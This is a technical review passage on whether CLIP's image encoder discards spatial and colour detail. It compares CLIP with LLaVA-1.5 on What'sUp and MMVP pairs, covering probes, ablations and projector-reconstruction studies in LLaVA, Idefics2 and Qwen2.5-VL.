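Scores on MMVP have risen a great deal since 2023, when Gemini led with 40.7%. In *AMVICC* (2026), Basappa, Goel and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Llama 3.2 90B did best, with a pair accuracy of 84.2% averaged over the nine patterns. Llama 4 Maverick followed with 77.4%, GPT-4o with 71.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 70.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 69.3%. Grok 4 came last, at 39.7%. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 70.7% for GPT-4o, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for Seed1.5-VL with extended reasoning turned off. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores are within one pair of Basappa and colleagues' results when those are counted over all 150 pairs.

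All eleven models that Basappa and colleagues tested beat guessing, so the 2023 finding that multimodal models do worse than chance on these pictures is out of date. The best model still did worse than the volunteers, who got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. On average, the models did worst on questions about position (52.3%), count (56.1%) and orientation (56.7%), and best on whether a particular feature is present (80.3%).

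The higher scores don't show whether CLIP's features caused the low ones. Seed1.5-VL has its own vision encoder, Qwen2.5-VL's pretraining updated its encoder, and all of these models have far stronger language models and far more training data than LLaVA-1.5. Because both the encoder and the language model changed, the improvement could come from either.

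## Telling left from right with the same frozen encoder

A cleaner way to test whether CLIP's features contain a detail is to keep the encoder fixed and change only how its output is read. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same frozen encoder. Li and colleagues published a longer version at the ACL conference in July 2025, with more language models and new ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time.

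### Photographs in which one object moves

Most of their evidence comes from What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs of household objects that Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* The photographs come in sets of four. In subset A, an object such as a mug is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In subset B, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop. Kamath and colleagues used a tripod and changed almost nothing within a set except the objects' positions. "Left" always means the viewer's left. People who labelled a sample of 100 pictures got all of them right.

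In the original task, a model picks one of four captions for each picture, so guessing gets 25%. CLIP ViT-L/14 got 26.1%, and the best of the 18 models that Kamath and colleagues tested got 47.8%. Li and colleagues split each set into two pairs, for example left/right and on/under, and measured pair accuracy. Subset A has 103 sets and subset B has 102. (The benchmark's paper has these totals the other way round, but the published percentages fit only this split.)

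CLIP ranks the captions directly by cosine similarity, but LLaVA-1.5 produces text, so its answers must be scored differently. In the 2024 version, Li and colleagues asked a question such as "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the table?" and checked the written answer. The ACL version mainly uses yes-probability scoring, in which the model gets the picture with each caption separately and is asked whether the caption fits. The probability it gives to "yes" is that caption's score, and the caption with the higher score counts as the model's choice. Like CLIP's cosine similarity, this method gives each picture-caption pair a score, so both models do the same task.

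### 2 pairs against 96

The CLIP [CLS] embeddings of the left/right image pairs in subset A have an average cosine similarity of 0.995, well above the 0.95 that Tong and colleagues required for a CLIP-blind pair. CLIP got 2 of the 103 pairs right (1.9%), while LLaVA-1.5-7B got 96 right (93.2%).

CLIP's score is close to the 1.6% that the earlier calculation gave for two image vectors at this angle when the difference between the caption vectors is unrelated to left and right. Together with its individual accuracy of 49.0%, this score implies that CLIP gave both pictures the same caption in 97 pairs, got both right in 2 and got both wrong in 4.

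Since the encoder is frozen and prior knowledge doesn't help with pairs, the patch tokens must contain the information that distinguishes left from right in nearly all of these photographs. The encoder therefore has not strictly lost this detail in those photographs, however similar their [CLS] embeddings are.

The results are less tidy for the other relations. The table gives pair accuracy in per cent.

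| Pairs | Average CLIP cosine | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5, yes-probability | LLaVA-1.5, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right (subset A) | 0.995 | 1.9 | 93.2 | 98.1 |
| On/under (subset A) | 0.971 | 23.3 | 52.4 | 60.2 |
| Front/behind (subset B) | 0.902 | 7.8 | 52.9 | 97.1 |

The cosine similarity between two images' CLIP embeddings doesn't predict what LLaVA-1.5 can recover. The model does best on the pairs that CLIP places closest together. On the front/behind pairs, it gets only about half right with yes-probability scoring, even though their average similarity is too low to count as CLIP-blind.

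The front/behind results also show how much the scoring matters. The weights, pictures and patch tokens are the same in both columns, yet one gives 52.9% and the other 97.1%, so the lower figure can't be a measure of what the encoder lost. Most likely the model says "yes" more readily to one of the two captions regardless of the picture, though the pair scores alone don't prove that.

LLaVA-1.5's on/under results are weaker with either scoring method. The written answers are informative here because individual accuracy was 80.1%, which means the model got both pictures right in 62 pairs, gave the same answer twice in 41, and never got both wrong. So whenever its answer changed between the two pictures, it changed in the right direction. The model seems to respond to the difference but lean heavily towards one word. Kamath and colleagues had warned that subset A could encourage this bias,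 since a mug is usually on a table. The wording of the prompt also matters. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was quite low when the question ended with "Answer on or under", so they used "Choose from the two options" instead.

CLIP's on/under results show the same pattern. It matched both pictures correctly in 24 pairs, chose the same caption for both pictures in 79, and got both wrong in none. So even CLIP's own score reflects this difference to some extent.

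### MMVP with the encoder held fixed

Li and colleagues also rewrote the MMVP questions as captions to test CLIP and the multimodal models on the same task. CLIP got 14.0% of the 150 pairs right and LLaVA-1.5-7B got 36.0%. LLaMA-3-V, which pairs the same frozen encoder with a later language model from Meta, got 50.0%. So with a better language model, half of even these CLIP-blind pairs can be answered correctly. The failures on the other half don't establish that the encoder lost the detail, since a still better language model might get more right.

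With written answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B got both pictures right in 25.3% of pairs, the same as guessing would give. But its accuracy on individual pictures was 61.7%, which rules out guessing. The two figures imply that it got both pictures right in 38 pairs, gave the same answer twice in 109 and got both wrong in 3. A model that guessed would get both right in about 37 or 38 pairs and both wrong in about as many. When LLaVA-1.5 gave different answers to the two pictures, it was right in 38 of 41 pairs.

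A test in the 2024 version removes the effect of such repetition. For each pair, it picks the picture for which the model scores the first caption higher relative to the second. A constant bias towards one caption then cancels out, and guessing gets 50%. LLaVA-1.5 got 73.3% and CLIP 64.0%. CLIP's result is more than three standard errors above chance, so even the [CLS] embeddings of CLIP-blind pairs hold some of the detail in a form that can be detected by comparing them with CLIP's caption embeddings.

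The decoding method behind the 6-point gain mentioned earlier is Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding, or M3ID. It computes the log-probability of each possible next token twice, once with the image (*c*) and once without it (*u*). It then scores the token as

*c* + (e^(λt) − 1)(*c* − *u*)

where *t* is the token's position in the answer and λ is 0.15. Tokens that the image makes more likely gain, and the correction grows from a weight of 0.16 at the first token to about 3.5 at the tenth, because models tend to rely less on the image as an answer gets longer. The method leaves the choice alone when the model already gives some token a probability above 0.6. The gain, measured on written answers, amounts to 9 more pairs, 47 instead of 38. Switching from written answers to yes-probabilities adds 16 pairs, so the choice of scoring accounts for more than the better decoding does.

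### Which difference from CLIP matters

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, its use of patch tokens, its language model, and its access to the question when it processes the image. Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences, mostly on the left/right pairs.

**Training data.** They fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's 1.2 million training samples, keeping the image encoder frozen. About 13,500 of those samples (roughly 1%) contain a phrase such as "on the left". By comparison, Kamath and colleagues found spatial prepositions of any kind in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large web collection. Pair accuracy in subset A stayed at about 2% after fine-tuning. It was 1.0% when they added hard negatives, which are captions with "left" and "right" swapped that CLIP must learn to reject.

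This comparison is less fair to CLIP than it looks. CLIP needs captions, so Li and colleagues used one randomly chosen answer from each of LLaVA's conversations as the caption. LLaVA also had the questions, without which an answer like "left" means little. They also lacked the resources to train CLIP from scratch or use larger batches.

In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 annotated images, raising the share of captions that state a true spatial relation to as much as 100%. The models averaged 50.0% on What'sUp left/right, the same as chance, and more relational captions made no difference. Even when every caption stated a relation, the text vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. CLIP's loss puts only weak pressure on the model to distinguish left from right, and this seems to affect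 the text encoder too. These training runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but the results make it hard to blame CLIP's failure solely on a shortage of captions that state spatial relations.

Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 twice with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of all the language model's weights. The model got 71 left/right pairs right (68.9%) with the usual 576 patch tokens, but only 9 (8.7%) with just the [CLS] token.

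The LoRA version scored 68.9%, while the released LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 93.2% with the same encoder and the same kind of input. The difference, 25 of 103 pairs, comes purely from how the projector and language model were trained. Someone who tested only the LoRA version would have seen it fail on almost a third of the pairs and might have blamed CLIP. The same caution applies to the released model's on/under score.

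If patch tokens help LLaVA, they might help CLIP as well. Li and colleagues tried two existing ways of training a contrastive model on them, PACL and SPARC. PACL adds a small network that maps each patch token to 768 numbers, so that training can align individual patches with the caption's vector. SPARC compares every patch with every caption token, discards the weak matches, and builds one visual vector for each caption token from the remaining patches. It then averages these vectors, which by itself loses their order, so Li and colleagues added rotary position embeddings to preserve the layout. LLaMA-type language models use these embeddings to encode each token's position in a sequence.

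The best of these variants reached 22.3%, or 23 pairs, up from 2. This gain is hard to interpret because a score that had begun to respond to the pictures in random directions would also rise towards 25%. Patch tokens and positions probably do help, but they clearly leave CLIP far below LLaVA.

**A stronger text encoder.** CLIP's text encoder is an obvious possible cause of its errors. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested how well the encoder's embedding of a caption tracks an edit to that caption, compared with a simple record of which words occur. The embedding kept 94% of the word record's signal for colours but only 19% for spatial relations. The relation could still be identified at the position of the relation word, but the encoder mostly lost it when summarising the sentence in one vector.

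Yet replacing the text encoder did not help. Li and colleagues substituted a version of LLaMA-2 converted to encode text, with a trainable two-layer network on top, and got 1.0%, or 2.9% with hard negatives. Only one combination raised the score noticeably, to 26.2%. It used SigLIP, another contrastive model, with the LLaMA-2 text encoder, hard negatives and an image encoder that was free to change. Its individual accuracy of 56.3% implies that it got both pictures right in 27 pairs and both wrong in 14, so it may have learned something, though the result is noisy. The improvement did not carry over to left/right questions about ordinary photographs.

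For the last ablation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA with a contrastive loss so that it produced one vector for an image and compared it with a caption's vector by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. This model got 95.1% of left/right pairs correct when the prompt included the question alongside the image, and 0.0% when it didn't.

This overturns the 2024 version's suggestion that comparing vectors with a dot product might be what limits CLIP. A dot product works almost perfectly when the image vector comes from a model that has already been given the question. The result also shows that producing text isn't essential. The problem arises when a model has to compress a picture into one vector before anything indicates which detail will matter, as CLIP always must.

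### What the [CLS]-only result can mean

LLaVA-1.5's score falls to 8.7% when it receives only the [CLS] token. That vector may have completely lost the information about left and right, or the model may not have learned to read it, since only about one in a hundred training samples mentions left or right.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested the single vector directly, in ten CLIP-type encoders that don't include LLaVA's. They used the fact that a mirror swaps left and right. If z(I) is the vector for a picture and z(FI) the vector for its mirror image, then

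z⁻ = ½ [z(I) − z(FI)]

keeps only what the mirror reverses. Everything that is the same in both pictures, such as the identity of the objects, cancels. On subset A of What'sUp, linear probes on z⁻ told left from right with an accuracy of 77% to 99%, and probes on the whole vector managed 65% to 94%. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a smaller relative of LLaVA's encoder, the figures were 77.1% and 67.4%. They tested the probes on objects that were not in the training data.

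So in these encoders the single image vector does contain the left-right difference for these photographs, but comparing it with CLIP's caption vectors doesn't reveal it. The average margin by which two captions separate left pictures from right ones is the product of the distance between the average left and right image vectors, the distance between the two caption vectors, and the cosine of the angle between those two differences. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou traced the problem to the angle. The difference between ordinary "left of" and "right of" captions was almost perpendicular to the difference between the images, with a cosine of at most 0.079 in absolute value. They then searched a million captions for a pair that would do better. Nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance. On the tenth, an ungrammatical pair of captions about a blanket and a chair reached a median accuracy of 68% over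 repeated splits of the data.

Failure to learn is therefore the more likely explanation for the [CLS]-only LLaVA's result on What'sUp. The obvious next experiment would be a linear probe on the [CLS] vector from that model's own encoder.

A second experiment by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou suggests the opposite. They pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright, so the "left" and "right" pictures differ only in which object is on which side. Probes on the single vector distinguished side-by-side from vertical arrangements at least 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified which object was on which side between 46% and 59% of the time, and several nonlinear ones did hardly any better. The patch tokens of the same pictures retained this information. A fixed formula that weights each patch by its position, with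 no trained parameters, identified the full arrangement out of four possibilities in 81% to 99% of cases.

The two experiments require a reader to extract different information from the vector. In What'sUp, the table stays where it is and only the mug moves, so it may be enough for the vector to record that something small is on the left side of the picture. The pasted pictures always have an object on both sides, so the vector has to record which object is on which side. This difference seems to be the best explanation for why What'sUp is easier, although nobody has tested it directly.

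LLaVA-1.5 may use the same shortcut on What'sUp, but other results make it unlikely that the shortcut fully explains its success. Li and colleagues tested two-object questions on ordinary photographs from the COCO and GQA collections, where either object can be anywhere. LLaVA-1.5 got 82.3% of individual pictures right on COCO and 90.7% on GQA, while CLIP got 51.1% and 49.1%, with chance at 50%.

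### Does the question reweight the patches?

Li and colleagues list "prompt-based weighting" among the reasons for LLaVA's success. They mean that the question determines how much each patch token counts, so a question about the mug gives more weight to the mug's patches. Their best evidence that the question matters is the contrastive experiment, with results of 95.1% and 0.0%. Whether weighting is the right description depends on the order of the prompt.

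LLaVA's prompt puts the image before the question. Its language model, Vicuna, is causal, so each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The question therefore cannot change the vectors at the 576 image positions in any of Vicuna's 32 layers, and so cannot make a patch more prominent that way.

What the question can change is how later tokens read the image. At a token of the question or the answer, an attention head adds up the contributions of the image positions as

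Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ comes from image position j and doesn't depend on the question, while the weight aⱼ does, so in that sense the question changes how the patches are weighted. But by the middle layers vⱼ holds more than the content of one square, because the image positions have been exchanging information for many layers. The vector at the mug's position may already encode that there is a table to its right. The language model may work out much of the layout before it reaches the question, and then use the question only to select from the result.

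Findings from newer models fit this explanation better than they fit pure reweighting. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, using pictures of three objects in a row, some of them assembled from What'sUp photographs. They trained linear probes on each object's projected image tokens to predict whether it came first, second or third, and the probes were almost perfect on new pictures. The same probes also worked on the background, where patches of empty space near an object encoded that object's position, in strips across the picture.

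They then took the vector at the last token of the prompt from a run with one picture and question, and inserted it into a run with a second picture and question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, doing this at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour of the object in the second picture at the position the first question had asked about. From layer 23 on, the model instead named the colour from the first picture. So the model first represents the object by its position, as something like "the third object", and only then retrieves its colour. Most of the information about order came from the vision encoder, and the language model's own processing of the image tokens contributed less.

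If LLaVA-1.5 works like these models, picking out the mug's patches is a late and fairly small step, and much of the useful information about position isn't in those patches alone. But these models don't use LLaVA's frozen CLIP encoder. Li and colleagues' ablation establishes that the question has to be present, but they say they did not examine how LLaVA extracts the information internally.

### Colours and the objects they belong to

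CLIP's vectors also contain information about which colour belongs to which shape that its matching score doesn't reflect. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often scores the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" higher than the correct one. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether the image vector, the text vector or the match between them caused the error.

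Koishigarina and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model on computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped between 50% and 58% of the time on three datasets, where chance is 50%. They then trained separate linear probes on the image vectors and the caption vectors. A probe for cubes, for instance, predicted the cube's colour from the image vector alone, and was tested on combinations of objects and colours that were not in its training data. The probes were 95% to 99% accurate on images and 99% to 100% accurate on captions. Chance was 25% on one dataset and about 12% on the other two.

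Probes on high-dimensional vectors can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so the study included control encoders trained from scratch only to report which colours were present, with no need to link a colour to an object. Probes on those encoders got 66% for images and 85% for captions. The caption result makes the 100% from CLIP's text vectors less impressive, but the gap between CLIP and the control is large for images.

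CLIP's image and text vectors thus both record which colour goes with which object, but along unrelated directions. To align them, Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text vectors by a trained 768 × 768 matrix. They left both encoders frozen and used captions with swapped colours as wrong answers in training. Accuracy on new combinations rose to between 94% and 97%, with no change to the image vectors, which are the same 768 numbers per image used to define CLIP-blind pairs.

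The trained matrix helps less with spatial relations. The one trained on colours and objects left CLIP's four-way accuracy on What'sUp at 31%. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on half of the benchmark's own data, it reached 54% on the other half. LLaVA-1.5 gets 62.1% on subset A and 74.0% on subset B in the four-way task without training on What'sUp. The single vector evidently holds some usable information about where objects are, but this is harder to extract than colour. An experiment by Kamath and colleagues suggests why. They took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under it, added the one for a bowl under it, and checked whether the nearest of four candidates was the bowl on the table. This worked 9% of the time, compared with 61% for the same arithmetic with colours.

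LLaVA doesn't always outperform a simple probe. Another test is to detect whether there is a red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vector were more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects in the picture. Earlier work by Campbell and colleagues, which Koishigarina and colleagues adapted, had found that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on this task. Part of the difference comes from training, since the classifiers were trained on 800 examples for each number of objects and LLaVA was given none. Still, the classifiers' accuracy shows that the encoder had captured the detail.

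### Limits of the comparison

Li and colleagues note that their conclusions rest mainly on one encoder and a small number of benchmarks. The main figure comes from 103 pairs of staged photographs with two clearly visible objects. It is weak evidence about small objects, crowded scenes or fine texture, where the encoder may well discard more.

They also report two benchmarks on which CLIP beats LLaVA-1.5. In pair accuracy, CLIP scores 40.0% to LLaVA-1.5's 32.9% on EqBen-mini, and 87.7% to 57.9% on COCO-Counterfactuals, though CLIP embeddings were used to help select the pairs in the second benchmark. Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that CLIP learns many rare concepts from its web data, while models like LLaVA are trained on too few examples to connect those concepts to words. A frozen encoder can therefore supply information that CLIP's simple matching uses but a seven-billion-parameter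 language model does not.

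## Reconstructing CLIP's features from the projector's output

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 receives all its information about a picture through the projector. It tells left from right in 96 of 103 pairs of photographs, so the projector must have passed that detail on in those cases. Where the model fails, the projector may have lost detail that CLIP's patch tokens contained. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues (a different group from Li, Koh and Du) looked for such losses by comparing the vectors that enter a projector with those that leave it. They checked whether similar images stay similar, then trained networks to undo the projection.

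They concluded that projectors substantially distort visual features and that the loss explains some wrong answers. Their measurements support a milder conclusion about LLaVA, that its projector rearranges CLIP's features a great deal but probably keeps most of their content. The high errors for the two other models they tested may come from the reconstruction networks rather than the projectors.

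### Three projectors

The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaVA's two-layer MLP processes each patch token separately and keeps all 576. Idefics2, from Hugging Face, uses a perceiver resampler, in which each of 64 learned vectors attends to all the patch tokens and takes a weighted mixture of them. Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba, joins each group of four neighbouring patch tokens into one vector, leaving 144, and passes each vector through a two-layer MLP.

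| Model | Into the projector | Out of the projector | Numbers out per number in | Projector parameters | Reconstruction network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 | 21 million | 27 million |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.4 | 743 million | 844 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.7 | 45 million | 843 million |

Of the three projectors, only LLaVA's outputs more numbers than it takes in. This makes the other two more likely to lose information, though they may not lose any, since the features of real photographs may vary in far fewer ways than their length allows.

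### Which images stay neighbours

The first measure is the k-nearest-neighbour overlap ratio. For an image x in some collection, let N_before(x, k) be the k images whose vectors lie closest to x's before the projector, and N_after(x, k) the k closest after it. Then

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the ratio is 0.67. Li and colleagues averaged the ratio over all images in each of three collections, using 10, 50 and 100 nearest neighbours. To save computation, they represented each image by the average of its tokens.

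LLaVA's overlap ranged from 52% to 62%, Idefics2's from 45% to 51%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 8% to 16%. The highest value, 61.6%, comes from the smallest collection (1,131 images, with k at 100), where two random lists of neighbours would share about 9%.

The ratio also depends on how the images are compared. In a check on LLaVA's features, the overlap for ten neighbours was 55% with averaged tokens but 38% with all 576 tokens kept and the vectors scaled to equal length. The projector is the same in both cases, so a difference of 17 percentage points is large for a measure of what the projector loses, although Li and colleagues considered such differences minimal.

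A small example shows why the ratio can't measure strict loss. If image A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2), A's nearest neighbour is B. A projector that multiplies the first number by 3 moves B to (3, 0), so A's nearest neighbour becomes C. The overlap for A with k = 1 drops from 100% to zero, even though dividing by 3 restores everything. The overlap can also be nearly perfect when a detail is permanently lost. For example, if only one small number in a long vector depends on whether a dog faces left or right, a projector could delete that number without changing most images' neighbours.

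Li and colleagues partly allow for this in the footnote mentioned earlier, but they distinguish rearranged features from lost ones less carefully in their title and abstract.

### Retrieving birds of the same species

If the reordering harms the features, searching for similar images should work less well after the projector. Li and colleagues tested this on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Recall at 5 is the percentage of photographs that have at least one photograph of the same species among their five nearest neighbors. The table gives recall at 5 with nearness measured by ordinary (Euclidean) distance and by the inner product, which depends differently on the vectors' lengths.

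| Model | Distance, before | Distance, after | Inner product, before | Inner product, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.82 | 17.22 | 24.78 | 20.49 |
| Idefics2 | 30.81 | 25.28 | 30.98 | 25.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.74 | 26.44 | 24.23 | 26.70 |

With ordinary distance, LLaVA's recall falls by 4.6 points, or 21% of its starting value. The paper's text gives the fall as 41.4%, but that figure fits a different entry in its results, LLaVA's recall at 1 with the inner product, which drops from 9.46 to 5.54.

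Qwen2.5-VL has by far the lowest neighbour overlap, but its retrieval improves. By the data processing inequality, the projector's output can't contain more information about the species than its input, so the improvement must come from how the embeddings are arranged. Much of it depends on the distance measure, since the gain is 14.7 points with ordinary distance and 2.5 with the inner product. If a projector can more than double recall without adding information, a one-fifth drop in LLaVA's recall doesn't show that its projector removed any. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL differs because its pretraining continued to update the encoder, which let the encoder and projector adapt to each other.

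Across individual photographs, the rank correlation between neighbour overlap and retrieval success was about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.2 to 0.3 for Idefics2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Photographs that keep more of their neighbours are thus slightly easier to match with a photograph of another bird of the same species.

### Undoing the projection

Reconstruction comes closer to testing for loss. If some network can recover the patch tokens from the projector's output, their content must still be there. Li and colleagues trained one network f per model on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. If z_ij is the patch token in row i and column j of the picture and P is the projector's output, the loss for that patch is

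L_ij = ‖z_ij − f(P)_ij‖²

and training minimises its sum over all patches and images. For LLaVA, f was a three-layer MLP. The projectors of Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL change the number of tokens, so for these models f was a 16-layer transformer.

On COCO test images, the average loss was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues label these losses as mean squared errors, and they normalised the features before training using the dataset's mean and standard deviation. If they normalised each of the 1,024 features separately, every feature would have a variance of 1, and a network that ignored its input and always predicted the average would score about 1. LLaVA's 0.087 would then mean that the network recovered about 91% of the variance. But they don't specify whether they scaled each feature separately or all of them together. With a single scale, the few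 features that vary most would dominate the average, and the loss could be low even if the network recovered the rest poorly.

Even on the favourable reading, recovering 91% of the variance doesn't mean recovering 91% of the visual detail. A projector that preserved 935 features perfectly and erased the other 89 would also score about 0.087, if the erased features were unrelated to the rest. That loss would matter for questions whose answers depend on the 89 erased features.

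A high loss is even harder to interpret because it may result from a weak reconstruction network. Li and colleagues trained two more networks to reconstruct LLaVA's patch tokens and compared all three on VizWiz, SeedBench and a set of food photographs. The 27-million-parameter MLP had a loss of 0.050 to 0.056, a larger MLP 0.064 to 0.070, and a 40-million-parameter transformer 0.228 to 0.237. The transformer's loss was more than four times the smaller MLP's, even though the projector and its output were identical. The main results for the same three collections are 0.106 to 0.115, about twice the smaller MLP's loss here, so training details evidently matter too. Since the networks for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were transformers, the gap between those models and LLaVA partly reflects how hard the reconstruction networks are to train.

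The reconstruction seems to have failed altogether for Qwen2.5-VL. Its average loss is 1.069 on all five image collections, while the other models' losses vary from one collection to the next. That is slightly worse than always predicting the average, which would give a loss of about 1. The projector's output still retrieves the right bird species more often than the patch tokens do, so it clearly contains a lot about the picture, and the high loss shouldn't be taken to mean that almost nothing about the patch tokens survives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether the projector lost information or the reconstruction network failed to learn.

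Idefics2's 0.796 falls between these cases. Its resampler compresses the image into 64 vectors, so it may well discard detail, but we can't tell how much from the reconstruction loss.

Two smaller experiments fit this reading of LLaVA's result. In the first, Li and colleagues looked for the rotation that best aligns the averaged vectors after the projector with those before it, and even the best rotation left a large error. An MLP can recover most of the features while a rotation can't, as one would expect if the projector bends and stretches the space but keeps its content. In the second, they tried to reconstruct the image's pixels. The error was 0.213 from LLaVA's patch tokens and 0.244 from the projector's output, and both sets of reconstructions preserved outlines similarly well. They call this experiment inconclusive, partly because the image decoder limits the quality of any reconstruction.

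### Reconstruction error and wrong answers

Li and colleagues also found that higher reconstruction loss went with worse captioning of COCO images across the three models. LLaVA had the lowest loss and the highest captioning score, and Qwen2.5-VL had the highest loss and the lowest score. But the comparison covers only three models, and the captioning scores are doubtful. They use CIDEr, which rewards wording that matches human captions, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 13 to LLaVA's 81. Li and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL is particularly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

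Comparing images within each model is fairer. On COCO, the rank correlation between an image's reconstruction loss and its caption score was −0.077 for LLaVA, −0.214 for Idefics2 and 0.001 for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA, reconstruction loss therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, though the quarter of images with the highest loss got a CIDEr score of 74.0 and the quarter with the lowest got 87.0.

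One test uses VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind and low-vision people took to get questions answered. Some of the photographs have masks showing which region contains the answer. For LLaVA, a high loss in the masked patches went with lower accuracy, while a high loss elsewhere went with slightly higher accuracy. For Idefics2, a high loss anywhere went with lower accuracy, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relation. In one example, LLaVA answered "18" to the question "What is the fifth number?" The correct answer was 8, and the patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss in the picture.

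LLaVA's contrast between marked and unmarked patches would be expected if the projector lost detail that the answer needed, or if small or blurred writing is hard for every part of the system. In the second case, such patches may have unusual features that a network trained on COCO reconstructs badly, and the language model may misread them for unrelated reasons. Li and colleagues report only correlations. To distinguish the two explanations, one could correct the projector's output in the high-loss patches and see whether the answer changes.

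### Whether the nonlinearity loses anything

A linear projector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers need not lose any information. It computes p = Wz + b from a patch token z, and if the matrix W has full rank, then

z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(p − b)

recovers the token exactly. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same argument to show that even a random matrix can preserve everything. If its entries come from a normal distribution and it has at least as many outputs as the features have dimensions, it has full rank with probability 1. Applying a one-to-one function to each output afterwards changes nothing.

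The GELU between the two layers of LLaVA-1.5's projector isn't one-to-one. It maps both −0.5 and −1.05 to about −0.154, so a hidden unit's output may fit two different inputs. But each positive output comes from exactly one input, which is also positive. If 1,024 of the 4,096 hidden units have positive inputs and linearly independent weights, those units alone determine the patch token. The second layer is a square matrix, which is invertible except in special cases, so the hidden units' outputs can usually be recovered from the projector's output. There is therefore no reason to expect the projector's dimensions or nonlinearity to make any of the token unrecoverable. Training could still shrink some directions until they are lost to rounding or are too small for the language model to use, and only measurement can rule that out.

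The nonlinear layer can make information easier to read out, as in the earlier example where the answer was the product of two features. A full-rank linear projector can't help a linear readout there, because any linear function of its output is also a linear function of its input. An MLP could compute the product and output it in a form the language model can use directly. But it can't restore detail that the patch tokens lack or compare one patch with another.

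The language model also has nonlinear layers, so it could do this work itself. A nonlinear projector would therefore probably help a little, mostly when training is limited.

### Linear and nonlinear projectors compared

A single linear map can transfer a good deal of visual information to a language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and used image captions to train a matrix between them. With a CLIP encoder, this system got a CIDEr score of 54.9 on COCO, compared with 47.5 for a version that also tuned the encoder and added trainable layers to the language model. For animal photographs, 59% of the captions named the right animal.

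The linear map did less well on questions about pictures. Given four example questions first, the CLIP version answered 40.3% correctly, compared with 37.0% for the language model with no picture. But the version with the extra training reached only 41.5%, so the map's linearity doesn't seem to have been the main limit.

The choice of encoder mattered more. With BEIT, which was trained on images without text, 13% of captions named the right animal, though the wrong guesses were usually similar animals. Merullo and colleagues found that linear probes on BEIT's features also distinguished fine categories less well than probes on CLIP's, so the weakness was present before the projection.

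LLaVA originally used a linear projector. In one step toward LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues replaced it with the two-layer MLP and changed nothing else. Accuracy on GQA's questions about photographs rose from 46.8% to 47.3%, and the score on MME, a set of yes-or-no perception questions, rose from 1,324 to 1,355. The MME gain was about a sixteenth of the gain from the previous step, in which adding one question-answering dataset and a clearer instruction about the answer format raised the score from 810 to 1,324.

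*To Preserve or To Compress* (Lin, Chen et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with LLaMA 2 as the language model. At 336 pixels, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, the MLP scored only slightly higher than the linear projector, with 63.2% against 62.5% on GQA and 56.4% against 56.2% on TextVQA. At 224 pixels the MLP led by more, 3.5 points on GQA and 4.8 on SEED-Bench. It's not obvious why the gap should depend on resolution, and each result comes from a single training run.

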